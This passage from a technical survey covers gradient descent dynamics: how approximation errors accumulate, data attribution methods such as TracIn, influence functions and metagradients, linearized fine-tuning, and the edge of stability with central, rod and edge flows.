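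A stable ranking of influences is not enough to add up one-step effects. Lowering the inner product between different inputs from 0.9 to 0.1 in the ten-example model leaves the ranking unchanged, with each example still influencing itself most and the other nine equally. But the neighbours' combined pull on the first step is now only 0.09, while the wrong label's pull is still 0.10, so the tenth prediction moves straight towards −1 with no zig-zag. Ren's finding therefore supports claims about which examples matter to each other, but predicting whether and where the path turns requires the actual sizes of the influences and, with several classes, their directions, which a norm leaves out.

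### How errors accumulate

There are two ways to add up approximate steps, and their errors behave very differently.

One way to add up one-step effects is to record a real run and compute the first-order effect at each parameter setting it visited. If the error per step is at most Cη², where η is the learning rate, then after N steps the total error is at most NCη² = CTη, where T = Nη is the training time. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves this bound. Jeffares and colleagues added up their first-order changes this way, which helps explain why the total stayed so accurate.

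The other is to forecast a run, starting each approximate step where the last approximate step ended. Now an early error changes every later gradient. Let e_k be the distance between the approximate and the true parameters after k steps. The gradients at the two points differ by at most βe_k, so

e_{k+1} ≤ (1 + ηβ) e_k + Cη²

Starting from e₀ = 0 and adding up the geometric series gives

e_N ≤ Cη² · [(1 + ηβ)^N − 1]/(ηβ) ≤ (Cη/β)(e^{βT} − 1)

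The last step uses 1 + ηβ ≤ e^{ηβ}. For fixed β and T, the bound is still proportional to η, but the exponent βT can be very large. Cohen and colleagues' small network reached a sharpness of 2/η, and β can't be smaller than the sharpness. With β = 2/η, the exponent is 2N, twice the number of steps. Real runs take thousands of steps. Even if each step's error were only 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic, the exponential bound would exceed 1 after 19 steps, and the slightly tighter expression before it, which grows like 3^N, would exceed 1 after 35.

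The bound is this loose because it assumes every error grows as fast as β allows. On a parabola with curvature S, one step multiplies the gap between two runs by 1 − ηS. If S lies between 0 and 2/η, the gap shrinks. It grows by a factor of 1 + ηβ only when the curvature is −β, the most negative value β allows.

In *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Elkabetz and Cohen (2021) turned this observation into a theorem about how closely gradient descent follows gradient flow. They used a result from numerical analysis in which the growth factor's exponent depends on the most negative curvature near the path instead of on β. For example, 5,000 steps with η = 0.01 give T = 50. With β = 200, the old growth factor is e^{10,000}. If the curvature never falls below −0.1, the new one is e⁵, or about 148.

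How small η has to be then depends on the shape of the loss. If the curvature is at least some positive number in every direction, one learning rate works for any length of run. If the curvature is never negative but can be zero, η has to shrink like 1/T. If negative curvature persists, η may have to shrink exponentially in T. Elkabetz and Cohen prove that when networks with ReLU-like activations start near zero, the curvature along their gradient-flow paths is far less negative than at arbitrary points of the loss. They use this to extend a convergence proof for deep linear networks from gradient flow to gradient descent. In their experiments on simple networks, reducing the step size often changed the path only slightly.

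The theorem doesn't make forecasts reliable at β = 2/η, because β still multiplies the error outside the exponent. Even with no negative curvature, the theorem requires η < ε/(βγT) to guarantee staying within a distance ε of gradient flow, where γ is the largest gradient norm near the path. Substituting β = 2/η gives ε > 2γT. Gradient flow can travel at most γT in time T, so the guarantee allows an error of twice the greatest distance it could travel. The theorem is therefore a good reply to the exponential bound at small learning rates, but it stops being useful around the learning rates at which sharpness reaches 2/η.

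### Tracing a prediction back to its training data

Engineers add up one-step effects to find out which training examples are responsible for a prediction. Four methods give different answers, partly because they measure different things.

The *path-kernel formula*, which Pedro Domingos published in 2020, adds up everything. Under gradient flow each training example i moves the output on x at a rate of −ℓᵢ′K(x, xᵢ), where ℓᵢ′ is the slope of its loss with respect to its own output. Integrating over the run gives

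f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ℓᵢ′(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

This is exact for gradient flow on a differentiable network, even one that learns features, because K_t is the kernel at time t. It can only be applied after training, because K_t isn't known beforehand.

*TracIn*, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in the same year, is a related practical method. For each training example, it takes the inner product of that example's loss gradient with the loss gradient of a test example. It does this at only a few saved checkpoints to save computation, then weights each product by the learning rate and adds them up across checkpoints.

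*Influence functions* estimate how far the minimum would move if example i were removed, assuming that training has reached one, and don't require following the run. To first order, the parameters shift by H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where H is the Hessian of the total loss.

The fourth method differentiates through the whole run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training example a weight wᵢ = 1 in the loss and calculate how the final test loss would respond to a small change in each weight. For plain SGD the calculation starts with v_N, the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters, and works backwards:

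v_t = (I − ηH_t) v_{t+1}

Here H_t is the Hessian of the minibatch loss at step t, and example i contributes −η∇ℓᵢ(θ_t)·v_{t+1} whenever it is in the minibatch. TracIn uses the test gradient at step t in place of v_{t+1}, so it ignores how later training changes the effect. The same factors I − ηH_t also shrink or amplify errors in a forecast.

Duplicated data shows the difference. Suppose we train f(x) = θx from θ = 0 on two copies of the same example, with input 1 and target 1, at learning rate η = 0.1. We want to know how the prediction on that input changes if we remove one copy.

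| Estimated change in the prediction | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Actual retraining | −0.241 | −0.00003 |
| Summed one-step contributions | −0.446 | −0.500 |
| Influence function at the final parameters | −0.054 | about 0 |
| Differentiation through the run | −0.134 | about 0 |

Summing the one-step effects gives each copy half the credit for what the model learned, which describes the actual run fairly. But it predicts the result of retraining very poorly, because the model can learn the same thing from the remaining copy. The influence function is inaccurate at step 10, when the model hasn't reached its minimum. Differentiating through the run is more accurate at that step but still inadequate, because removing half the data is far from a small change in the weights.

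### Predicting what retraining would do

The usual test removes random subsets of the training data, retrains the model on the remaining data each time, and computes the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses. A score of 1 means the method ordered all the retrained models correctly. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the original initialization and data order in every retraining, so only the set of training examples changed.

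With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, their method scored 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. The existing methods were TRAK and EK-FAC, two scalable approximations to influence functions. They aim to predict the average over many random initializations, so judging them on a single run is somewhat harsh. Their raw predictions were also the wrong order of magnitude.

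Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, ran the method again with 300 retrained models for each removal fraction.

| Model | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned on short stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The drop on CIFAR-10 is expected because a first-order expansion in the data weights becomes less accurate as more data is removed. The amount removed hardly matters for the fine-tuned model, which suggests that fine-tuning's response to its data is much closer to linear, though the two runs also differ in many other ways.

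Neither comparison includes TracIn or the path-kernel formula. But Chen and colleagues say, citing earlier work, that both influence functions and methods that trace the training trajectory have often matched retraining poorly. A low score would not refute the path-kernel formula, as the duplicated example shows.

These scores are also the best evidence here that small perturbations need not grow exponentially over a full run. If typical perturbations grew roughly as e^{βT}, a linear prediction of the effect of removing 500 images would be worthless. However, the researchers chose training procedures that respond smoothly to the data weights, and Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard ones don't. In a chaotic run, the derivative may be correct but useless for prediction. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced the underlying algorithm and applied it to models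 with up to 2 billion parameters. It treats modifying the training procedure to be "metasmooth" as half of the problem. One simple fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and count those as the initialization, though this ignores the data used in those steps.

The method also takes a lot of compute, because each test example needs its own backward pass through training, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as the training itself. Chen and colleagues tried to cover 500 test images with 50 backward passes by measuring combinations of the images. Their best score with 1% removed was 0.34, compared with 0.91 for the full calculation.

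Ordinary influence functions are poor at predicting the effect of retraining a neural network without a given example. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues split this mismatch into five parts. Influence functions start from the trained parameters instead of a fresh initialization; in practice they include a damping term that penalizes moving far; they assume training has converged when it hasn't; they linearize; and they solve the resulting equations only approximately. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions often roughly predict the result of a different procedure, which starts from the trained model and tries to undo the fit to one example while keeping the other predictions and the parameters close to where they are. Such estimates can still help to find mislabelled or influential examples. The mismatch with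 retraining arises mainly because this local change to the trained model differs from retraining, rather than because influence functions approximate the local change badly.

### When one linearization covers the whole run

One-step effects are easier to add up if K barely changes during training. A single expansion around the starting parameters then covers the entire run, as in the wide-network proofs, and the sum has a closed form. Outside very wide networks, fine-tuning is the most promising place to look for a nearly constant K, because a pretrained model's parameters may not have to move far.

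Sun's toy network, with output ab and loss ½(ab − 1)², shows how the accuracy of linearization can depend on where training starts. Its tangent kernel is a² + b². If gradient flow starts at a = b = 0.9, like a pretrained model that is nearly right, the kernel rises from 1.62 to 2 over the run. At time 1 the true output is 0.969, and the model linearized at the start gives 0.962. If gradient flow starts at a = b = 0.1, the kernel grows a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2. At time 4.6 the true output is 0.99, but the linearized model has only reached 0.10. The linearization fails here because feature learning makes the network much more responsive as it trains, while the linearized model keeps using the initial kernel.

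Measurements on real networks support this. In head-probing experiments, Ren and colleagues found that the kernel of a pretrained backbone changed more slowly during fine-tuning than that of a randomly initialized one, although all the networks reached 100% training accuracy. For language models, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel's size changes during fine-tuning while its directional structure stays remarkably stable. Much of the linear theory still applies in that case. If every entry of K grows by the same factor, gradient flow passes through the same predictions in the same order, only faster, so rescaling time accounts for the difference. The remaining changes in direction can be treated as a perturbation.

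*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) also does not assume a constant kernel. It bounds how much the kernel varies up to the stopping time and adds a term for this variation to the prediction error. The hidden dimension must be large enough, but it can be finite.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, force the issue by adding a penalty ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from the pretrained parameters θ₀. Without the penalty, their bound on the distance travelled grows in proportion to training time. With it, the bound levels off at a value proportional to 1/λ. From this they bound the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearization. The proofs cover squared error and gradient descent, whereas the experiments use cross-entropy and AdamW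 to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA. These are their results for classifying the sentiment of sentences from film reviews:

| Penalty λ | Distance moved | Output gap to the linearized model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A strong penalty brings the two models closer but lowers accuracy somewhat. With λ = 0.5, the parameters moved less than a third as far as with no penalty, yet the gap between the models was larger. Staying close to the pretrained parameters evidently doesn't guarantee linear behaviour at these distances. Even at λ = 10, the gap is only 18% smaller than in ordinary fine-tuning, so this table doesn't fully support the paper's title.

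Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tried to forecast accuracy from the initial kernel's condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, with a small constant added to both). They tested four choices of which weights to train, each on the same four datasets. For three of the choices, datasets with a lower condition number always had higher accuracy, but two datasets broke this pattern for the fourth. Because the datasets also differ in difficulty, comparing four of them gives only weak evidence that the condition number predicts accuracy. On a dataset of film reviews, the condition number ranged from about 10 to 5,900 depending on which weights they trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%.

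They say that ordinary fine-tuning isn't always linear, and they cite experiments by Malladi and colleagues in which some prompt-based fine-tuning followed the kernel prediction and some did not. A meaningful prompt was important in those experiments because it turns the new task into something close to the word prediction the model already does, so the model has less left to learn.

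## Curvature, step size and the edge of stability

When the tangent kernel grows during training, linearization becomes inaccurate and gradient descent can become unstable. With squared error and predictions close to their targets, the Hessian is approximately JᵀJ, where the rows of J are the output gradients. The sharpness S, which is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, is then approximately the largest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, the matrix of tangent kernel values, so it grows with the kernel. In Sun's toy network, started from a = b = 0.9, the sharpness rises from 1.43 to 2. With η = 1.2, the stability threshold 2/η is about 1.67, so a run that starts in the stable range would have to leave it to reach the minimum.

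Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that real networks trained with full-batch gradient descent routinely violate the condition S < 2/η, where S is the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian) and η is the step size. This condition guarantees progress on a parabola and in the descent lemma. During training, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, a phase they called progressive sharpening. It then hovers around that value while the parameters oscillate, a regime they named the edge of stability. In this regime the loss goes up and down over short stretches but keeps falling over long ones.

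### One run through the threshold

Cohen, Damian and colleagues follow a typical case in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error and η = 0.01. At this step size the threshold is 200, as in the parabola example.

Gradient descent stayed close to gradient flow until the sharpness reached 200 near step 2,900. The parameters then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and the oscillations grew until the loss started to rise. On a parabola they would have kept growing, but here the sharpness dropped quickly to below 200 and the oscillations died down. The sharpness then rose slowly again and the cycle repeated. Around step 3,600 a second eigenvalue of the Hessian reached 200, after which the parameters oscillated in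 two directions at once, and later in three.

Over each short stretch of this run, the quadratic approximation correctly predicted the direction of the oscillation, and that it would grow while S was above 200 and shrink while S was below. It got the outcome wrong because it treats the curvature as fixed, but the oscillation changes the curvature. Cohen, Damian and colleagues therefore argue that the traditional theory gets the causes wrong. In their account, gradient descent converges because a feedback mechanism keeps the sharpness small, not because the sharpness happens to be small.

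### Why a better gradient flow doesn't help

Gradient flow has no stability threshold, so on the vision transformer it continued into regions where the sharpness was well above 200 and moved far from the gradient descent trajectory.

Numerical analysts have a standard way to improve such an approximation. They look for a slightly different differential equation that passes through the points the discrete algorithm visits. Barrett and Dherin applied this to gradient descent in 2021 and found that, to the next order in η, it follows gradient flow on the modified loss

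L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖²

The extra term penalizes large gradients, so researchers call the effect implicit gradient regularization. The parabola ½Sx² shows when the correction works. One step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies x by e^(−ηS), and the modified flow multiplies it by e^(−ηS − (ηS)²/2).

| ηS | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Modified flow |
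|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.135 | 0.018 |

At ηS = 0.5, the correction removes about two thirds of the error. At ηS = 2, the edge of stability, gradient descent keeps oscillating while the modified flow approaches zero even faster than the original flow. Adding more terms does not help. In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) show that the full series for the parabola converges only for ηS < 1. When ηS > 1, x changes sign at every step, which a smooth path governed by a first-order equation in x alone cannot do.

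Cohen, Damian and colleagues saw the same pattern in neural networks. The modified flow was slightly better than gradient flow while training was stable but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the discrepancy arises.

### Oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee explained the drop in sharpness in 2023 by taking the Taylor expansion of the loss one order further than usual. Suppose the parameters oscillate around a point θ̄ along the top eigenvector of the Hessian. Write v for the unit vector in that direction and x for the current displacement, so that θ = θ̄ + xv. The gradient at θ is then

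∇L(θ̄ + xv) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xS v + ½x²∇S

The middle term is the one that produces the oscillation, since a step against it sends the parameters back across the valley. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss. Differentiating L twice along v gives the curvature in that direction, which is S, and one more derivative gives the gradient of S. (The eigenvector also turns as θ̄ moves, but to first order this doesn't change the eigenvalue.)

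A gradient step from θ thus includes a small step of length ½ηx²‖∇S‖ in the direction that reduces sharpness fastest. Over two consecutive steps, one from x and one from roughly −x, the middle terms cancel because x changes sign, but the last terms add up because they depend on x². The parameters are therefore pushed towards flatter regions from either side of the valley.

The push is proportional to x², so it is negligible while the oscillation is small but suddenly dominates once the oscillation is large. This is why the sharpness in the vision transformer climbed slowly and fell abruptly. Damian, Nichani and Lee called this mechanism self-stabilization. They also proved that, under certain conditions and with one eigenvalue at the threshold, gradient descent approximately follows the path it would take if it were constrained to the region where S ≤ 2/η.

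Self-stabilization is still a local result, since the expansion holds only near θ̄. But unlike the quadratic approximation, it captures how the oscillation changes the curvature at the next steps. It does not explain why the sharpness rises in the first place, and progressive sharpening has no general theoretical explanation yet.

### Choosing the oscillation that holds the sharpness still

Tracking every oscillation is difficult, and the motion is often chaotic when there are several unstable directions. Cohen, Damian and colleagues instead look for a smooth path that the parameters follow on average, which they call a central flow.

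With one unstable direction the derivation is short. Average the expanded gradient over a stretch of time in which x swings many times. The average of x is zero, so the middle term disappears. Write σ² for the average of x², which is still unknown. Measuring time in steps, the averaged parameters then obey

dθ̄/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

By the chain rule, the sharpness along this path changes at the rate

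dS/dt = −η ∇S·∇L − ½ησ²‖∇S‖²

While progressive sharpening is going on, the first term is positive. The second is the downward push from the oscillation. In experiments the sharpness stays near 2/η, so Cohen, Damian and colleagues set dS/dt to zero and solve for the only unknown:

σ² = −2 ∇S·∇L / ‖∇S‖²

They don't derive the size of the oscillation from the dynamics of x. They infer it from the observation that the sharpness stops rising.

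Substituting σ² back into the equation removes from the gradient its component along ∇S. The path slides along the boundary of the stable region, going downhill as fast as it can without crossing. The rate at which the loss changes is now

dL/dt = −η[‖∇L‖² − (∇S·∇L)²/‖∇S‖²]

The bracket is never negative and never exceeds ‖∇L‖², so the loss along the central flow can't rise, and it falls no faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point. Both statements are theorems about the central flow, and they apply to gradient descent only to the extent that gradient descent follows it.

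When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². Three conditions determine Σ. No eigenvalue may rise past 2/η, oscillation occurs only in directions whose curvature equals 2/η, and Σ must be a valid covariance matrix. If no eigenvalue has reached the threshold, Σ is zero and the central flow reduces to gradient flow.

The learning rate η sets the speed along the path and, through the stability threshold 2/η, the region the path must stay in. A larger η makes training faster but confines it to flatter parts of the loss surface.

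### The smallest example

Two parameters are enough to see the whole mechanism. Take

L(x, y) = ½yx² − cy

with c > 0. At x = 0 the sharpness is y, and the second term rewards increasing y, so this loss has progressive sharpening built in. Gradient descent gives

x → (1 − ηy)x

y → y + η(c − ½x²)

The central flow predicts σ² = 2c, because ∇S points along y with length 1 and ∇S·∇L = −c when x = 0.

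Let η = 0.01 and c = 2, so that the threshold is 200 and the predicted average of x² is 4. Each step raises y by 0.015 when |x| is 1, leaves it unchanged when |x| is 2, and lowers it by 0.025 when |x| is 3. |x| grows whenever y is above 200 and shrinks whenever y is below. If x = 1 when y reaches 200, |x| and y follow a loop that takes a little over 300 steps, with |x| ranging from 1 to about 3.2 and y from about 198.9 to 201.1. Over the loop, x² averages 4 but doesn't settle there.

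That average doesn't depend on the shape of the loop. Adding up the updates to y over T steps and rearranging gives

average of x² = 2c − 2(y_T − y₀)/(ηT)

which is exact. If y ends within 1 of where it started after 10,000 steps, the average of x² is within 0.02 of 4. All the argument needs is that y stays bounded, and this is the part that the central flow takes from experiment.

It isn't guaranteed. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) studies a close relative of this loss, with an extra cubic term in x and a slight tilt that keeps x from vanishing. Without a strong enough cubic term, each loop is a little larger than the last. Without the tilt, x can shrink to almost nothing while y is still below the threshold, and is then too small to stop y from rising far past 2/η. In Berthier's experiment, the eventual oscillation was so large that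 the run diverged. Berthier notes that real networks seem to damp their loops when one eigenvalue is at the threshold, but leaves open what property of the loss causes this.

### How well the central flow predicts real runs

Cohen, Damian and colleagues compared the central flow with gradient descent on six architectures. They trained three image networks on part of CIFAR-10 and three sequence models on a synthetic sorting task, with both squared error and cross-entropy. They started the flow and gradient descent at the same parameters and ran them side by side.

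The distance between the two generally stayed small over thousands of steps and was much smaller than the distance to gradient flow. The network's outputs generally agreed too. In the vision transformer, Σ matched the measured size of the oscillations in each of three unstable directions, although the oscillations looked erratic. I think this is the strongest evidence for the theory, because nobody fitted σ² or Σ to the measured oscillations. The agreement on sharpness is much weaker evidence, because it is built into the flow.

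The flow also predicts the loss curve that people see. An oscillating network sits partway up the walls of a valley, so its loss is higher than at the averaged parameters. Since the curvature in the oscillating directions is 2/η, the average excess is

½ × (2/η) × (total variance of the oscillation) = tr(Σ)/η

Adding this to the loss along the central flow gave a curve close to the smoothed training loss. A spiky loss curve is then the sum of a part that falls steadily and a part that reflects how strongly the parameters oscillate.

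The central flow's prediction error grows faster at larger learning rates, and at very large ones gradient descent can diverge in the middle of training, which the flow never does. Gradually replacing the smooth activation GELU with ReLU makes the approximation steadily worse, as expected, because the theory relies on third derivatives. Large spikes can make the real run depart from the predicted path. Terms beyond third order also sometimes matter, and the flow's Σ is then slightly wrong, so it drifts away from the real run. These last two problems were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error, and the researchers don't know why.

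The derivation is informal. The experiments cover only full-batch training of small networks, because simulating the flow requires repeated estimates of the top eigenvectors and of third derivatives. Cohen, Damian and colleagues expect the same results at larger scale, since others have seen the edge of stability on ImageNet and on machine translation, but they could not run the flow at that scale.

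### What oscillation does for RMSProp

RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, keeps a running average ν of each parameter's squared gradient and divides that parameter's step by √ν. People often say this adapts the step to the curvature, but it isn't obvious how it could, because the algorithm never computes a second derivative.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues start with a simplified version that has a single ν for the whole network, so that the actual step size is η/√ν. Its stability limit is (η/√ν)S = 2. If S rises above this limit, the parameters oscillate. That lowers S, as in gradient descent, but it also makes the gradients larger, which raises ν and shortens the step. Training therefore hovers around the limit, and rearranging gives

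η/√ν ≈ 2/S

This is the largest stable step at the current parameters. The algorithm finds it without measuring S, because the oscillation adds information about curvature to the gradients.

The step size no longer depends on the learning rate η. At the edge of stability, η only controls how strongly the oscillation pushes towards flatter regions. For example, when ν has no memory, every step has length η, so the parameters oscillate about η/2 to either side of the centre and σ² is about η²/4.

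Raising η often slows progress at first, because more of the movement goes into reducing sharpness. Later it speeds progress up, because flatter regions allow longer steps. In a simulation to test this, a flow with the same step-size rule but no push towards flatness moved into sharper regions, had to take smaller steps, and ended up slower than the true central flow. The same comparison for full RMSProp gave the same result.

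Full RMSProp has a separate step size for each parameter. Let P be the diagonal matrix of inverse step sizes √ν/η. Once ν has caught up with the current parameters, the central flow implies that P minimizes

tr(P) + (1/η²) Σᵢ gᵢ²/Pᵢ

subject to the stability condition that 2P − H has no negative eigenvalues, where gᵢ is the gradient for parameter i. Minimizing tr(P) favours long steps, which is sensible. The other term is odd. The sum Σᵢ gᵢ²/Pᵢ is the rate at which the loss falls, so making it small slows training down. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues dropped that term and computed P from the rest, the loss fell faster at the points they tested. This is a good example of what a local theory can offer. It identifies a specific flaw in a popular optimizer, and someone could try to fix it.

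### Three ways to follow an oscillating optimizer

The central flow holds the sharpness at 2/η by construction, so it can't describe how the sharpness oscillates around that value or explain why the oscillations stay bounded. Work published in 2026 tries to model these oscillations.

| Model | What it follows | How it sets the size of the oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| Central flow | The time-averaged parameters | Picks the value that stops the sharpness from passing 2/η |
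| Rod flow | The midpoint of two consecutive positions and half the gap between them | A differential equation driven by the gradients at both positions |
| Edge flow | The centre, direction and size of the oscillation | A differential equation with growth rate S − 2/η |

*Rod flow* (February) treats two consecutive positions of gradient descent as the ends of a rod. Let m be the midpoint and d half the difference between them. Adding two successive updates gives

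m_{t+1} − m_t = −(η/2)[∇L(m_t + d_t) + ∇L(m_t − d_t)]

which involves no approximation. At the edge of stability d flips sign at every step, so no smooth equation can follow it, but the matrix ddᵀ stays nearly constant. Regis and Chewi write an exact update for ddᵀ as well and then turn both updates into differential equations. This is where the approximation comes in, because it assumes that both quantities change little from one step to the next.

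They prove that the rod grows on a parabola exactly when S > 2/η, and that on the loss ½Sx² − ¼Qx⁴ it settles at a finite length, where d² = (S − 2/η)/Q. With η = 0.01, S = 210 and Q = 10, this gives d = 1, and gradient descent does bounce between −1 and 1. This stabilization differs from the one Damian, Nichani and Lee found. The midpoint stays at zero, where the curvature is still 210, and the bouncing stops growing only because the gradient further out is weaker than it would be on a parabola. In the networks discussed so far, the parameters move to a place where the curvature is lower.

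Rod flow was about as accurate as central flow on real networks. It did better on a convolutional network and somewhat worse on a multilayer perceptron and a transformer. Regis and Chewi started these comparisons only after gradient descent had passed the turbulent first phase at the threshold.

That phase is the focus of Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, published in June. Marion argues that rod flow's rule for the length of the rod fails to capture self-stabilization at the onset, and replaces it with something simpler. The centre follows the average gradient at the two ends, as in rod flow. The direction turns towards the top eigenvector of the Hessian. If time advances by η per step, the size x of the oscillation obeys

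dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

Because x takes time to grow, the sharpness overshoots 2/η and then oscillates around it with decreasing amplitude. Marion compared edge flow with gradient descent on four architectures and found this overshoot in both methods. On a convolutional network trained on 1,000 images, edge flow and central flow stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent, so edge flow's extra detail made little difference to the long-run path. The timing of edge flow's oscillations was often slightly off, and it was sensitive to how finely Marion divided each step and to the small initial value of x.

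Edge flow also suggests an explanation for the loss spikes at the onset. When x becomes large, the average gradient changes direction sharply, and a full-length step overshoots the turn. On a small network, dividing each step into eight removed the spikes, and finer division also kept training stable at learning rates where gradient descent diverged. Each smaller step takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary one, which makes the method impractical for a whole run, but it might be worthwhile near the onset. Starting from a larger x also reduced the overshoot. Marion infers that a little noise along the top eigenvector might stabilize large training runs, but this has not been tested.

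The model covers only full-batch gradient descent. Marion leaves for later a bound on the model's error and a proof that its feedback loop stabilizes the sharpness.

### When is the central flow the right limit?

A rigorous theory would need a limit in which gradient descent becomes the central flow. Letting the learning rate η go to zero won't work, because the stability threshold 2/η then goes to infinity and training never reaches the edge of stability. In September, Berthier proposed a different limit, in which η stays fixed and the loss is g + εh, where g forms a steep valley with a flat floor and εh is a gentle slope along it.

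Gradient descent then has three timescales. The parameters jump across the valley at every step, the loops of self-stabilization take a number of steps proportional to 1/√ε, and movement along the valley floor takes a number proportional to 1/ε. With ε = 0.0001, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps, up to constant factors.

In the two-parameter example, c corresponds to ε. Dividing c by 100 makes the approach to the threshold take 100 times longer, but the loops last only 10 times longer and are 10 times smaller relative to the threshold. As c shrinks, the loops become negligible, leaving the central flow, in which y rises to 2/η and stops there. Berthier derives this in general. The variance σ² in the central flow is the average of x² over one loop, which makes precise the vague "time average" in the original derivation.

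The same analysis explains why fluctuations die down with one unstable direction but persist with two. With one direction, the oscillation can settle at the constant size that balances progressive sharpening. With two, holding both eigenvalues at 2/η usually requires a covariance matrix of rank two. The parameters oscillate along a single line at any moment, which gives only rank one, so the line must keep changing direction for the average to match the required covariance. Berthier also observed this in a small network, where the fluctuations shrank until a second eigenvalue reached the threshold and then grew again.

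Berthier's method matches terms of equal size in ε but doesn't bound the remainder, so it isn't a proof. It also assumes that the limiting path stays in the stable part of the valley, which fails in the example without the tilt. Berthier calls the results conjectures with strong supporting evidence, which seems fair.

### One function behind rod flow and central flow

In November, Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derived both flows from a function that Litman had introduced earlier in the year. The edge coupling takes two parameter settings:

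A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

Setting the edge coupling's derivative with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w), so w′ is one gradient step from w. Setting its derivative with respect to w′ to zero makes w one gradient step from w′. Both conditions hold only when gradient descent stays at one point or alternates between two. Two-point oscillations are therefore critical points of the edge coupling, just as fixed points of gradient descent are critical points of the loss.

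On the parabola, half the edge coupling is

½Sm² + ½(S − 2/η)d²

in terms of the midpoint m and the half-difference d. Going downhill in m brings the midpoint to the minimum. Going uphill in d makes the oscillation grow when S > 2/η and shrink when S < 2/η, at the same rate as in edge flow. Regis and Chewi show that rod flow in general is this combination, descent in the midpoint and ascent in the half-difference. The new version corrects an error in their February equations and can follow gradient descent through the onset, which answers Marion's objection.

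Replacing the loss in the edge coupling with its local quadratic approximation around the midpoint gives the central flow. The covariance of the oscillation then acts as a Lagrange multiplier, which enforces a constraint, instead of changing according to its own equation. In terms of Berthier's three speeds, rod flow averages over the jumps across the valley but keeps the loops, while central flow averages over both. Neither is more correct, and which one to use depends on whether the onset matters.

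The derivation also extends central flows to momentum methods, including Adam, which the original theory didn't cover. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) had presented a rod flow for Adam in May. In one of the November experiments, which trained a multilayer perceptron with AdamW, the central flow and the rod flow both held the rescaled sharpness at the right value and stayed closer to the optimizer's trajectory than a flow that ignores oscillation.

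The unification shows that two models with different starting assumptions describe the same structure, which makes it less likely that the central flow's success was a coincidence. The evidence that either flow stays close to gradient descent on a neural network is still experimental, because the unification doesn't bound the distance between them.

### Minibatches lower the threshold

Almost everyone trains with minibatches, where full-batch sharpness is the wrong measure of stability. Suppose the training set has two examples whose losses are parabolas in one parameter x, both with their minimum at zero, with curvatures 0 and 200. The full-batch loss has curvature 100, well below the threshold of 200 at η = 0.01, and gradient descent reaches the minimum in a single step. SGD with one example at a time multiplies x by 1 or −1 at each step, so it never gets closer. If the larger curvature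 is 210 instead, the full-batch sharpness is only 105, but SGD multiplies |x| by 1.1 on about half the steps and diverges.

Andreyev and Beneventano proposed a suitable replacement in 2024, the curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient. They found that its average hovers around 2/η during SGD, while the full-batch sharpness stays lower, and called this regime the edge of stochastic stability. A 2026 paper by Andreyev and colleagues covers SGD with momentum. Jastrzębski and colleagues had studied the link between SGD's step size and the curvature along its path before the full-batch work of 2021. According to Cohen, Damian and colleagues, the evidence so far indicates that SGD pushes towards flatter regions more strongly than full-batch gradient descent does.

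The feedback between oscillation and curvature seems to persist in practical training, but the central flow doesn't carry over directly. Two SGD runs from the same starting point see their data in different orders and can end up in different places, so there may be no single smooth path that both oscillate around. Cohen, Damian and colleagues suggest the more modest goal of finding an equation that predicts the loss curve or the network's outputs without predicting the parameters.

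## Symmetries and conserved quantities

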